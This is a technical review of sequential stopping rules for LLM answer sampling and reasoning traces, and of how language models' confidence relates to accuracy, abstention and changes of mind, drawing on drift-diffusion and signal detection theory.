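*Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) gives the required lead when there are two possible answers as ln((1 − δ)/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p)), rounded up, where p is the rate of the more common answer and δ is the acceptable chance of error. With δ at 0.05, the required lead is 2 if p is 0.9 and 15 if p is 0.55. In practice, the program does not know p. The table shows what happens if it always requires a lead of four.

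| True rate of the commoner answer | Commoner answer wins | Average samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | 5.0 |
| 0.7 | 97% | 9.3 |
| 0.6 | 84% | 13.4 |
| 0.55 | 69% | 15.2 |

The program spends more samples on close questions, but not enough to keep its error rate at 5 per cent.

*CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applies the test to self-consistency. It considers only the two most frequent answers so far and tests whether they are equally common or the leader has a share of 0.5001. These hypotheses are so close that one sample changes the log-likelihood ratio by only 0.0002. At conventional error rates of 5 per cent for declaring a false leader and 10 per cent for missing a real one, ConSol would need a lead of more than 14,000 samples to stop. Lee and colleagues therefore accepted a very high rate of missed leaders, which brings the stopping limit close to zero. Wald's bound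 on the chance of declaring a false leader then approaches 1, so ConSol has no useful guarantee.

It still used 64 to 89 per cent fewer tokens than taking 40 samples per question, across five combinations of model and test. Accuracy changed by at most 1.5 percentage points in four of them. In the other, o3-mini at low effort on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 70 to 80 per cent, a difference of three problems. Most questions had one clearly dominant answer, which a loose rule can find as well as a strict one.

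### More than two answers

The two-option test compares hypotheses fixed before sampling. With an open question, the program learns the possible answers only from the samples. Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that the leading answer can change partway through, so the accumulated total is for the wrong answer and the program has to start again. Each restart adds another chance of error. More answers also mean more chances for one to get ahead by luck. A common answer may also not have appeared yet. An answer that a model gives 20 per cent of the time has an 11 per cent chance of being missing from the first ten samples.

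Newer methods use bets to decide when to stop sampling. A hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that a particular answer will come up more often than a rival. If that answer is not more common, the gambler's wealth cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Large wealth is therefore evidence that the answer is more common than its rival. Because this bound holds whenever the program stops, the program can check the wealth after every sample.

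Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, use such bets to certify that one answer, chosen before sampling, is the model's most frequent. The wealth from betting on answer r against a rival a is

wealth = (1 + λ)^N(r) × (1 − λ)^N(a)

where N counts how often each answer has appeared and λ is the share of wealth at stake. For an error rate of 5 per cent, CITE requires a wealth of 60. With a stake of 0.4, that takes 13 appearances of r in a row. CITE averages over several stakes, because the best one depends on the unknown rates. It also puts a lower limit on the rate of r and an upper limit on the rate of any answer not yet seen, and stops only when the lower limit for r is higher. After 12 samples, an unseen answer could still have a rate of up to about 35 per cent by this calculation.

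If the samples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, CITE guarantees that the chance of ever certifying an answer that is not the most frequent stays below a chosen level, however many answers are possible. On a benchmark of emergency-room decisions, it certified at least 98 per cent of Qwen3-30B's answers after about 12 samples on average. A test with the same error level but a fixed number of samples certified only 11 per cent with 256 samples or more. CITE needs many more samples when the answers are less concentrated, about 234 in a simulation meant to resemble a typical language model.

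Choosing the answer in advance is awkward, since users normally want to certify whichever answer leads. Singh and Chowdhury instead run a separate bet for every answer that appears and certify an answer only if the model gives it more than half the time. If the model gives an answer at rate θ and the allowed error is α, certification takes roughly

ln(1/α) / [θ ln(2θ) + (1 − θ) ln(2(1 − θ))]

samples. For a rate of 0.7 and an error of 5 per cent, this is about 36, compared with 9.3 in the worked example. The difference arises because the program has to rule out every rate up to 0.5, whereas the worked example only had to rule out 0.3.

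The methods so far count answers, each drawn at random from probabilities that the model has already calculated by the end of a trace. In one trace, a Llama model gave the four options probabilities of 0.26, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.10. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses all four numbers. In its ASC-D method, each trace multiplies the wealth of a bet on answer k against answer j by 1 + λ(θₖ − θⱼ), where θₖ and θⱼ are the probabilities of the two answers at the end of that trace. Sampling stops when the leading answer's wealth against every other answer is large enough. As with CITE, the guarantee limits the chance of returning an answer that is not the model's most frequent.

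On 90 multiple-choice questions, ASC-D needed 46 to 96 per cent fewer traces than an established rule that counts answers. It used 25 traces instead of 46 when the average gap between the top two answers was 0.61, and 77 instead of 1,733 when the gap was 0.10. However, the experimenters produced the narrow gaps by flattening the model's answer probabilities afterwards. With the original probabilities and a limit of 128 traces, ASC-D found the most frequent answer in 91 per cent of runs for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 89 per cent for CITE. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 57 and 38 per cent. ASC-D helps least with models that end every trace nearly certain of their answer, because the probabilities then contain little more information than the answer itself.

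### Stopping inside one trace

A program can also stop a single reasoning trace early by forcing a provisional answer at intervals, as in the experiments on the commitment boundary, and stopping when that answer looks final. Unlike the samples above, each provisional answer is based on the same text as the last plus a few more sentences, so ten identical answers provide much less evidence than ten independent samples that agree.

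In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) stopped traces of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model once three provisional answers in a row agreed and contained no hedging word such as "wait". On MATH-500, those answers were right 50.5 per cent of the time, compared with 90.7 per cent when the same traces ran to the end. None of the 3,520 agreement-based rules they then tested met the standards for accuracy and savings that they had set in advance. At a saving of 28 per cent of tokens, the best of these rules lost 6.0 percentage points of accuracy. DEER, a rule that stops when the model gives its provisional answer a high enough probability, lost 0.5 points.

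Confidence is therefore a better signal than agreement, but a fixed confidence threshold never stops a trace that remains uncertain. Such traces are expensive. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, found that wrong traces averaged more than 25,000 tokens and correct ones 12,000. Their method, CoDE-Stop, ends a trace in either of two cases. One is that confidence reaches a threshold, which starts near 0.9 and rises over the first two steps. The other is that signs of trouble accumulate:

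D = Σ vᵢ (ln(T/Tᵢ) + 1)

Here vᵢ is 1 if step i is unstable and 0 otherwise, Tᵢ is the number of tokens up to that step, and T is the number so far. A step is unstable if twice its confidence minus the previous confidence is below 0.55. A fall from 0.7 to 0.6 is unstable because it gives 0.5, but a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 is stable because it gives 0.7. An unstable step at token 1,000 contributes 1 when it happens and 3.3 by token 10,000. The total therefore partly measures length, because it keeps growing as the trace gets longer, even without new unstable steps.

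CoDE-Stop used 25 to 50 per cent fewer tokens than full-length reasoning. Confidence also tends to rise in traces that end in a wrong answer, so high confidence late in a trace does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Hosseini and colleagues therefore gave early instability more weight.

Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, also use two ways out. The program returns the current answer if confidence reaches an upper threshold and gives up if confidence falls below a lower one. The lower threshold rises with the number of tokens n:

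lower threshold = l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−c(n − sB)))

B is the token budget, and l and u are the lowest and highest values of the threshold. c determines how steeply the threshold rises, and s determines when. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, l = 0, u = 0.9, s = 0.5 and c = 0.001, the threshold is 0.04 after 2,000 tokens, 0.45 after 5,000 and 0.86 after 8,000. A trace whose confidence stays at 0.4 would end after about 4,800 tokens.

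Users choose an acceptable risk, and the program finds thresholds to meet it from a set of questions with known answers, 50 in the main experiments. It adds a safety margin because the set is small. If new questions resemble that set, the risk stays below the target with high probability. The upper threshold limits how often the program stops with a wrong answer, and the lower one limits how often it abandons a question the model would have solved. The upper threshold produced most of the token savings when three quarters of the questions were solvable. When half or fewer were solvable, many traces never reached high confidence, and adding the lower threshold saved many more tokens at similar accuracy. The lower threshold worked less well when the questions with known answers had shorter traces than the new ones.

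*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) describes a stopping method that does not need known answers. It accumulates two bets along the reasoning trace. One gains while a chosen signal, such as the stability of the provisional answer, stays above its own slow-moving average, and leads the model to answer. The other gains while the signal falls, and leads the model to give up. With about half the usual tokens, the method averaged 57 per cent accuracy over 12 combinations of model and test, compared with 44 per cent for the best version of *Conformal Thinking*. Its guarantee covers only false alarms about whether the signal is moving, so it does not protect against a model becoming steadily more certain of a wrong answer.

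These two-threshold rules resemble the drift-diffusion model, but their upper boundary stands for answering and their lower one for giving up, whereas each boundary in the diffusion model stands for an answer. The race between solving and abandoning that might explain people's times on ARC puzzles has the same two outcomes. In *Conformal Thinking*, the space between the thresholds narrows as the trace goes on, as it does with collapsing boundaries, but only because the lower threshold rises. The program gives up on a trace with weak evidence, while a person with collapsing boundaries eventually accepts weak evidence and answers.

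### Deadlines

Giving up is sensible if the only concern is wasted computation, but if an action is due at a fixed time, something has to happen even when the model has not finished. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez studied this case with simulated laboratory decisions in *Late but Valuable* (2026). They gave Claude Haiku 5.5 measurements of a sample and had it accept or reject the sample. They compared a fast mode, which answers directly, with a thinking mode, which can reason first. If the answer came late, the system rejected the sample automatically.

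Each answer's score was its expected gain over rejection, the automatic action, so an answer to reject scored zero. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, the thinking answers that arrived on time scored about 0.05 on average and the late ones about 0.25. Haiku tended to take longer when it found a good reason to accept. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens scored 0.53 on average, and none arrived in time.

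Measuring accuracy and speed separately would hide the fact that thinking helps more on the answers that arrive late. Suppose half of the answers are on time, with an average gain of 0.05, and the late half have an average gain of 0.35. Multiplying the on-time share by the overall average predicts a gain of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 per decision, but late answers don't count, so the actual gain is only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. In the experiment, the gain predicted this way was about twice the actual gain. These answers came from prompts that allowed 60 seconds, so nothing in the prompt called for a faster answer. In separate tests where the prompt stated the actual cutoff, short deadlines still removed nearly all of thinking's advantage over the fast mode.

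A person who has to answer at a deadline can still use partial evidence, but the laboratory system discards it. A program could use some of that evidence by requesting a provisional answer just before the deadline. It could also lower the confidence it requires as the deadline approaches, which would be a true collapsing boundary. Neither CoDE-Stop nor *Conformal Thinking* lowers the required confidence, which rises in one and stays constant in the other.

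A boundary set in tokens also cannot guarantee an answer by a deadline. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B on one processor from 8 to 56, total output tripled, but each answer came more slowly. The number of tokens an answer could contain within a 45-second deadline fell from 1,500 to about 600, and the share of thinking answers that arrived in time fell from 79.2 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

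### When further samples confirm a mistake

The sampling rules can only find the model's most frequent answer, which may be wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 70 per cent of the time. A majority of three samples is then correct 22 per cent of the time, and the lead-of-four rule 3 per cent, because both rules select the more frequent answer more reliably than a single sample does. In the ASC-D experiment, every method found the most frequent answer at least 95 per cent of the time, but that answer was correct only about 72 per cent of the time.

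Majority voting often makes a correct answer less likely on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew at least 64 samples for each GPQA Diamond question from two small models. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57 per cent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 66 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34 to 37 per cent for Qwen and from 27 to 31 per cent for Llama, because accuracy improved greatly on a few questions. Stopping early when the samples agreed did not avoid the harm. On the questions where Llama's samples agreed most, the majority answer was right only 29 per cent of the time.

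Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance that two such answers matched was 38 per cent without reasoning and 51 per cent with it. The chance was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. This did not make voting less useful overall, because reasoning also reduced, by a factor of 2.7, the number of questions the model usually got wrong.

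Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of asking several of them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84 per cent, while the best single model scored 91. The vote included weaker models, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole difference.

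In a diffusion model, an error of this kind corresponds to a drift that points the wrong way. With a drift rate of −0.5, moving the boundary from 1 to 2 to 3 lowers accuracy from 27 to 12 to 5 per cent. A higher boundary helps little even when the drift points weakly in the right direction. At a drift rate of 0.05, moving the boundary from 1 to 3 raises accuracy only from 52 to 57 per cent and takes nine times as long.

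People show the same limit. In *Thinking in Vain*, 151 participants judged which of two groups a person probably belonged to, given the size of each group and a description that fitted the stereotype of one of them. Most participants gave the stereotype far too much weight relative to group size. An evidence-accumulation model in which this imbalance distorts the drift accounted for their choices, confidence and response times together. The model predicts that extra caution brings sharply diminishing gains in accuracy. Data from 2,428 people in other reasoning studies fit this prediction, since thinking longer did not substantially help those with a strong bias correct their errors.

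Thinking longer can help a person if it changes how they weigh the evidence. Similarly, a longer reasoning trace can introduce a fact or method that changes the answer, which drawing more samples with the same prompt cannot do.

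## Confidence, calibration and the decision not to answer

A system that cannot correct a mistake may still be able to detect one. If its confidence is lower when it is wrong, it can decline to answer, ask for help or look for more evidence. Confidence here means the estimated probability that the chosen answer is correct.

### The same evidence at every decision

The drift-diffusion model explains choices and response times well but explains confidence poorly. A decision for option A always ends with the total evidence at +a, so the person always has the same amount of evidence for the chosen option. With a drift rate of 0.5 and a boundary of 1, the person should feel 73 per cent sure every time. But people's confidence varies even when every trial is equally hard. In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, people judging moving dots were faster and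 more accurate when they reported high confidence.

One solution is that people take elapsed time into account. Time is informative if trials differ in difficulty and the person doesn't know how hard each one is. Let half of the trials have a drift rate of 2 and the other half 0.5, with the boundary at 1. The likelihood of reaching the correct boundary at time t is proportional to exp(va − v²t/2), and that of reaching the wrong one to exp(−va − v²t/2). Adding up both kinds of trial gives

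P(correct | t) = [exp(2 − 2t) + exp(0.5 − t/8)] / [exp(2 − 2t) + exp(−2 − 2t) + exp(0.5 − t/8) + exp(−0.5 − t/8)]

| Decision time | Share of easy trials | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 77% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 0.87 |
| 1 | 34% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 7% | 0.75 |
| Very long | 0% | 0.73 |

All of these decisions end with a total of exactly 1 for the chosen option, but the slow ones deserve less confidence because they mostly come from hard trials. Even the fastest decisions include some from hard trials, where noise pushed the total quickly to a boundary.

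Slower decisions are less likely to be right only when compared with others made with the same boundary. If an instruction to be accurate raised the boundary to 2, decisions would take longer on average, but even the slowest would be right 88 per cent of the time.

Another solution is to assume that evidence keeps arriving after the choice, for instance because the brain is still processing what the eyes have just seen. With a drift rate of 1 and a boundary of 1, half a unit of time after the choice raises the average support for a correct choice from 1 to 1.5. After an error, the drift works against the choice, and the average support falls to 0.5. If support falls below zero on a particular trial, the person may change their mind.

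Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions*, discuss an earlier model in which confidence depends on evidence gathered after the choice and the drift rate varies between trials. A high drift rate produces a fast choice and then a rapid gain in support for it, so faster choices are more confident. But the model predicts a weaker link between time and confidence than people show. It is also hard to apply when people report their choice and confidence in a single response, because no time passes between the two. In a preregistered experiment, they found the best support for models in which confidence reflects the accumulated evidence minus a penalty for the time taken. The penalty was not exactly the right size for the task, so people seem to apply a general rule rather than compute the probability afresh.

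Race models explain varying confidence more easily, because the losing accumulator can be close or far behind the winner when the race ends. Calder-Travis and colleagues conclude that the drift-diffusion model does well enough for researchers to keep it.

Brain recordings support the idea that evidence accumulation continues after the choice. In *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence and changes of mind*, models that included evidence arriving after the choice fitted better for 13 of 15 patients, and patients formed their confidence an estimated 0.30 seconds after choosing. Patients with a longer delay were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

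This leaves open whether the later evidence joins the original total or a separate one. In *A single evidence accumulation process informs perceptual choices and subsequent confidence reports*, Grogan, Vermeylen and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge moving dots and then rate their confidence at their own pace. The behavioural data could not distinguish between one total and two, but they did show that people stop gathering evidence for a rating when they reach a boundary, not after a fixed time. The model with a single total reproduced the brain's electrical activity much better than its rivals. In particular, this activity already predicted the rating several hundred milliseconds before the person reported a choice. The journal's editors considered the evidence for a boundary stronger than the evidence for a single total, because the comparison with brain activity was qualitative and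 covered few alternative models.

Other results suggest that confidence begins to form before the choice is complete. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision in the parietal cortex*, found that shortly before a monkey reports its choice, neurons involved in accumulation carry information about whether that choice is correct. Balsdon, Wyart and Mamassian (2020), in *Confidence controls perceptual evidence accumulation*, found that people who are good at deciding how much evidence to gather are also good at judging their own accuracy.

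### Calibration, sensitivity and efficiency

Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity measure different qualities of confidence. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual frequency of being right, and metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The table shows three imaginary models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly.

| Model | Confidence | Calibration | Sensitivity (AUROC) |
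|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on every question | Perfect | 0.50 |
| B | 100% on the 80 right answers, 99% on the 20 wrong ones | Poor | 1.00 |
| C | 90% on 60 questions (54 right), 65% on 40 questions (26 right) | Perfect | 0.69 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Model A's confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding its errors. Model B, an example from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), is badly overconfident when it is wrong, but anyone who knew how its confidence related to its accuracy could spot every mistake.

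Sensitivity also depends on how well the model does the task itself. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for perception, represents each stimulus as a value on a scale. The values for the two kinds of stimulus follow overlapping normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and d′ is the distance between their means. An ideal observer answers according to which side of the midpoint the value falls on, and is more confident the further the value is from the midpoint. With a d′ of 1, this observer is right 69 per cent of the time and has an AUROC of 0.66. With a d′ of 2, the figures are 84 per cent and 0.80. Both observers use all of their information, so the difference in AUROC does not reflect a difference in self-knowledge.

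Metacognitive efficiency measures how informative confidence ratings are after correcting for task performance. It is meta-d′ divided by the actual d′, where meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed ratings. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the information behind the choice. If d′ is 2 and the ratio is 0.65, the ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.3.

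Servajean and Servajean measured this ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-way judgements, with at least 10,000 trials for each combination. In one, the model had to say whether the word "the" had been deleted from a sentence. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models' ratings were informative but always fell short of the ideal. AUROC mostly followed d′ and could be misleading. For example, it was lower when Mistral distinguished spoken from written sentences than when DeepSeek judged sentiment, although Mistral's ratings made better use of the available information.

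### Token probability, agreement and stated confidence

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in at least three ways. They can calculate the answer's probability from the logits, count how often repeated samples agree, or prompt the model for an estimate of its confidence.

When a model answers in one token without reasoning, the token's probability nearly matches the agreement between repeated samples, because sampling at a temperature of 1 reproduces the probabilities. The two can differ when the model reasons first. If every trace ends with a probability of 0.95 on its answer, but 60 per cent of the traces lead to A and 40 per cent to B, the token probability is 0.95 and the agreement is only about 0.6. This is because a single trace doesn't reveal the uncertainty about which line of reasoning the model will follow.

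Token probabilities are often too extreme. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training, but later training to follow instructions and please human raters worsens their calibration. Researchers can correct the probabilities by choosing the temperature that best matches them to accuracy on other questions. For Gemma 3 12B on a set of geography questions, that temperature was 3.3, so a logit margin of 5 gives a probability of 82 per cent instead of 99.3. With two options, the correction doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so it improves calibration and leaves sensitivity unchanged.

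A model's stated confidence comes from a new forward pass that rates an answer, and these ratings tend to be coarse. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a study in which more than 78 per cent of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers.

### Whether logits behave like evidence

A logit margin may predict accuracy without being evidence in the sense of a sequential sampling model. It could be a general preference that mixes relevant and irrelevant considerations. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested it against an ideal observer that receives

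d = Δ + ε

where Δ is the strength of the stimulus, positive for one answer and negative for the other, and ε is noise. The sign of d determines the choice and its size determines the confidence.

Plotted against stimulus strength, this observer's confidence rises for correct choices and falls for errors, a pattern known as the folded X. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, raising the strength from 0.5 to 2 raises the average size of d from 1.01 to 2.06 on correct choices, but lowers it from 0.64 to 0.37 on errors. Noise causes an error on a strong stimulus only when it outweighs the whole signal, and it rarely exceeds the signal by much.

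The language models saw simple images and had to say, for example, which of two circles was larger. Identical images produce identical logits, so the experimenters created noise by varying irrelevant details such as the exact position of the circles. They also asked the models which of two cities has more people, and questions about scenes of coloured objects blurred to different degrees.

| Prediction | Simple images | City populations | Blurred scenes |
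|---|---|---|---|
| Choices follow the strength of the evidence | Yes | Weakly | Not testable |
| The margin follows its strength and direction | Yes | Yes | Not testable |
| At equal strength, larger margins are more often right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Margins grow with strength when right and shrink when wrong | Yes, with one exception | Yes | Only the growth when right |

The results on simple images come from three models that answered directly and one reasoning model, Gemini Flash 3. When Qwen2.5-VL 7B compared the contrast of two patches, its margin predicted its accuracy better than the actual difference in contrast did. Gemma 3 was the exception, as its margins on wrong answers to the contrast task stayed flat. The city result is the most interesting because Qwen was right only 61.8 per cent of the time. The true ratio of populations predicted its choices poorly, yet its margins still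 showed the folded X, as expected if the noise comes from the model's stored information about each city.

On the blurred scenes, the margins for wrong answers stayed flat or rose slightly as the images became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues do not count this as a failure of the theory, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so nobody knows what the ideal observer's evidence would be. The argument is sound, but it means the strictest prediction can be tested only where the experimenter can specify the evidence, which isn't possible for most questions people ask chatbots.

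The four patterns also do not show that the margin is a probability. It could be raw evidence that ignores how reliable the evidence is. If so, the same margin would go with lower accuracy when the images are noisier, whereas a true probability of 80 per cent would correspond to 80 per cent accuracy at any noise level. Testing this would require varying the strength and the reliability of the evidence separately.

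### Temperature, variance and open questions

Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity from the criterion, which is the point on the evidence scale where the observer switches from one answer to the other. Both people and language models move their criterion when one kind of error becomes more serious. When Servajean and Servajean told GPT-5 that one particular answer was risky, its criterion shifted by more than 0.6 standard deviations, making it less likely to give that answer. For an observer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and no initial bias, a shift of 0.6 reduces how often the observer gives the risky answer from 16 to 5 per cent when it is wrong, and from 84 to 66 per cent when it is right.

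Changing a model's temperature changes more than its criterion. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) varied the temperature of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer as the evidence. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2 moved the criterion as expected, but it also raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.15, which a pure change of criterion would not do. Accuracy fell as well. Unlike a payoff, which changes only how a person responds to the same stimulus, temperature changes which answer the model gives.

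The study also examined whether the evidence varies more for right answers than for wrong ones, as it does for old items than for new ones in human memory experiments. The ratio of the spread for wrong answers to the spread for right answers was below 1 in all 42 conditions, which matches the human pattern. But this finding is fragile. For one Llama model, a regression gave a ratio of 0.78, while fitting the theory directly to the same data gave 1.17, which reverses the conclusion. In Cacioli's later paper, which used more data and grouped the evidence differently, the ratio was 1.18 for that model and between 0.78 and 1.01 for the other three.

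The later paper also corrects a scoring error. The program that marked the answers had missed 53 per cent of one model's correct answers and 26 per cent of another's, mostly because it overlooked correct names inside longer sentences. The earlier finding that less accurate models have more informative confidence disappeared with better marking. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, accuracy fell but confidence stayed about as informative in three of four models, so the apparent gain in sensitivity from temperature is also uncertain.

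An earlier version of the same paper used meta-d′, which Cacioli now considers meaningless for open questions. The measure requires a choice between two alternatives, with d′ describing the choice and meta-d′ describing the confidence. A model that answers "Who wrote this novel?" makes no such choice. If researchers treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives, they calculate both numbers from the same table of confidence and correctness, and their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does.

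The replacement is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

Here H is the entropy of being right or wrong, and I is the reduction in that entropy once the confidence is known. For the imaginary models above, the share is 0 for model A, 1 for B and 0.09 for C. Cacioli found values from 0.15 to 0.30 on a set of trivia questions, with the lowest values for science and technology in every model. The share compares the model with someone who knows which answers are right, so it doesn't measure efficiency in the sense of meta-d′, which compares the model with an ideal user of its own evidence. The share is useful for deciding whether to let a model abstain. If Llama-3-8B-Base answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident, its accuracy would rise by 26 points, from 48 to 74 per cent. Gemma-2, whose confidence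 was the least informative, would gain 17 points.

### Whether models act on their confidence

In those calculations, a researcher decides when to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models use their own confidence to decide whether to answer. The experiment had four phases and used 1,000 factual questions, each with four answer options.

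GPT-4o first answered every question and got 63.7 per cent right, which also gave the experimenters its confidence in each answer. They then offered a fifth option, not to answer, and warned that some questions might have no correct answer. GPT-4o now abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions. Confidence from the first phase predicted abstention much better than the difficulty of the question or its wording did. The fitted rule was

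P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp((confidence − 77) / 20))

with confidence in per cent. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at 77 per cent, and abstained about 73 per cent of the time at 57 per cent. A threshold of 77 per cent makes sense if a wrong answer costs 3.3 times as much as a right answer gains. Most benchmarks, by contrast, give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out, so the best strategy on them is always to guess.

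GPT-4o followed its abstention rule only loosely. Confidence was the best predictor of whether it abstained, but left most of the variation unexplained. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1 per cent. Its confidence had separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90, and skipping the 57 per cent of questions on which it was least confident should have raised accuracy on the rest to roughly 94 per cent.

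In the third phase, the experimenters changed Gemma 3 27B's activations. They averaged the activations over 25 questions where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, then subtracted the average over 25 questions where it barely did. Adding this difference at intermediate layers lowered abstention to 7.0 per cent, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5 per cent. A statistical analysis attributed 67 per cent of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26 per cent to a change in the rule that turns confidence into abstention.

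The intervention shows that these activations influence abstention. It is less clear whether they represent confidence in the answer, because the experimenters selected the questions partly by how much probability the model gave to abstaining. Adding the difference in activations may make abstaining less likely without changing the model's confidence in its answer. The 67 per cent figure has a similar weakness, because the probability of the abstention option is part of both the supposed cause and the outcome.

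In the last phase, the experimenters told the models to abstain below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100 per cent. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but not where it should have. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when

threshold = 1.8 × confidence − 97.6

At 80 per cent confidence, the threshold is 46 per cent instead of 80. Below 54 per cent confidence, GPT-4o usually abstained even with a threshold of zero. The multiplier was 0.66 for Gemma and close to 1 for DeepSeek, so an instruction to answer only when 80 per cent sure affects each model differently.

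Qwen2.5-VL 7B had a similar problem in the contrast task. The experimenters told it to withhold any answer that didn't have a 60 per cent chance of being right. It withheld 87.7 per cent of its answers, though 91 per cent of those were correct. The answers it gave were right 99.95 per cent of the time and were almost the same as those with the largest margins. The model therefore ranked its answers well but set its threshold for answering far too high.

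Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models of the abstention study, even after accounting for token probability. However, it was worse than token probability at separating right from wrong answers. The two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, and in Gemma, the activations just before the answer contained information about both. This suggests that a model's decision to abstain depends on more than how strongly it favors one answer. But the extra information did not make the decisions more accurate, so it may not reflect better self-knowledge.

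### Changes of mind

People sometimes reverse a choice within a fraction of a second, when late evidence shifts the accumulated total in favour of the other option. A language model that has answered receives no more evidence unless someone supplies it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, supplied it as advice. A model chose between two latitudes for a city and then saw an answer attributed to a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100 per cent. In half of the conditions, the first model could see its earlier answer, and in the others the experimenters had replaced it with "xx".

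A perfect reasoner would treat the advice as evidence. If it is 80 per cent confident in its answer, its odds of being right are 4 to 1. If a source with 70 per cent accuracy disagrees, those odds fall to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7 to 1. Its confidence is then 63 per cent, so it keeps its answer. If the source agrees instead, its confidence rises to 90 per cent. Seeing its earlier answer should make no difference, because that answer adds nothing to the evidence it came from.

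Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of cases when the answer was hidden and in 13.1 per cent when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when it received no opposing advice. Psychologists call this pattern choice-supportive bias in people. Random sampling may explain part of the difference, because the experimenters used a temperature of 1. If a model gives its two options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, two independent draws will differ 32 per cent of the time even though the probabilities stay the same. When the first answer is visible, the model may simply repeat it instead of drawing again.

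The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. Together, the two effects can make a model too reluctant to change its answer until someone objects, and then too quick to change it. They also complicate any confidence measure that shows a model its own answer, as stated confidence usually does, because seeing the answer can raise the rating.

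### Learning to predict one's own accuracy

Developers can train a model to give better confidence ratings. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. On new topics, predicted and actual accuracy had a correlation of 0.73. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04.

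What the models had learned depended on the question. On arithmetic problems close to the training examples, their confidence followed their accuracy almost perfectly. On unfamiliar topics, it followed the consistency of their answers instead:

consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M

where H(p) is the entropy of the probabilities p over the M options. A model that gives 97 per cent to one of four options and 1 per cent to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88. If the favoured option is wrong, its accuracy is 0.01. For a Qwen model tested on new medical topics, confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model never predicted an accuracy below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, although it did worse than that on many questions because it reliably chose the same wrong option.

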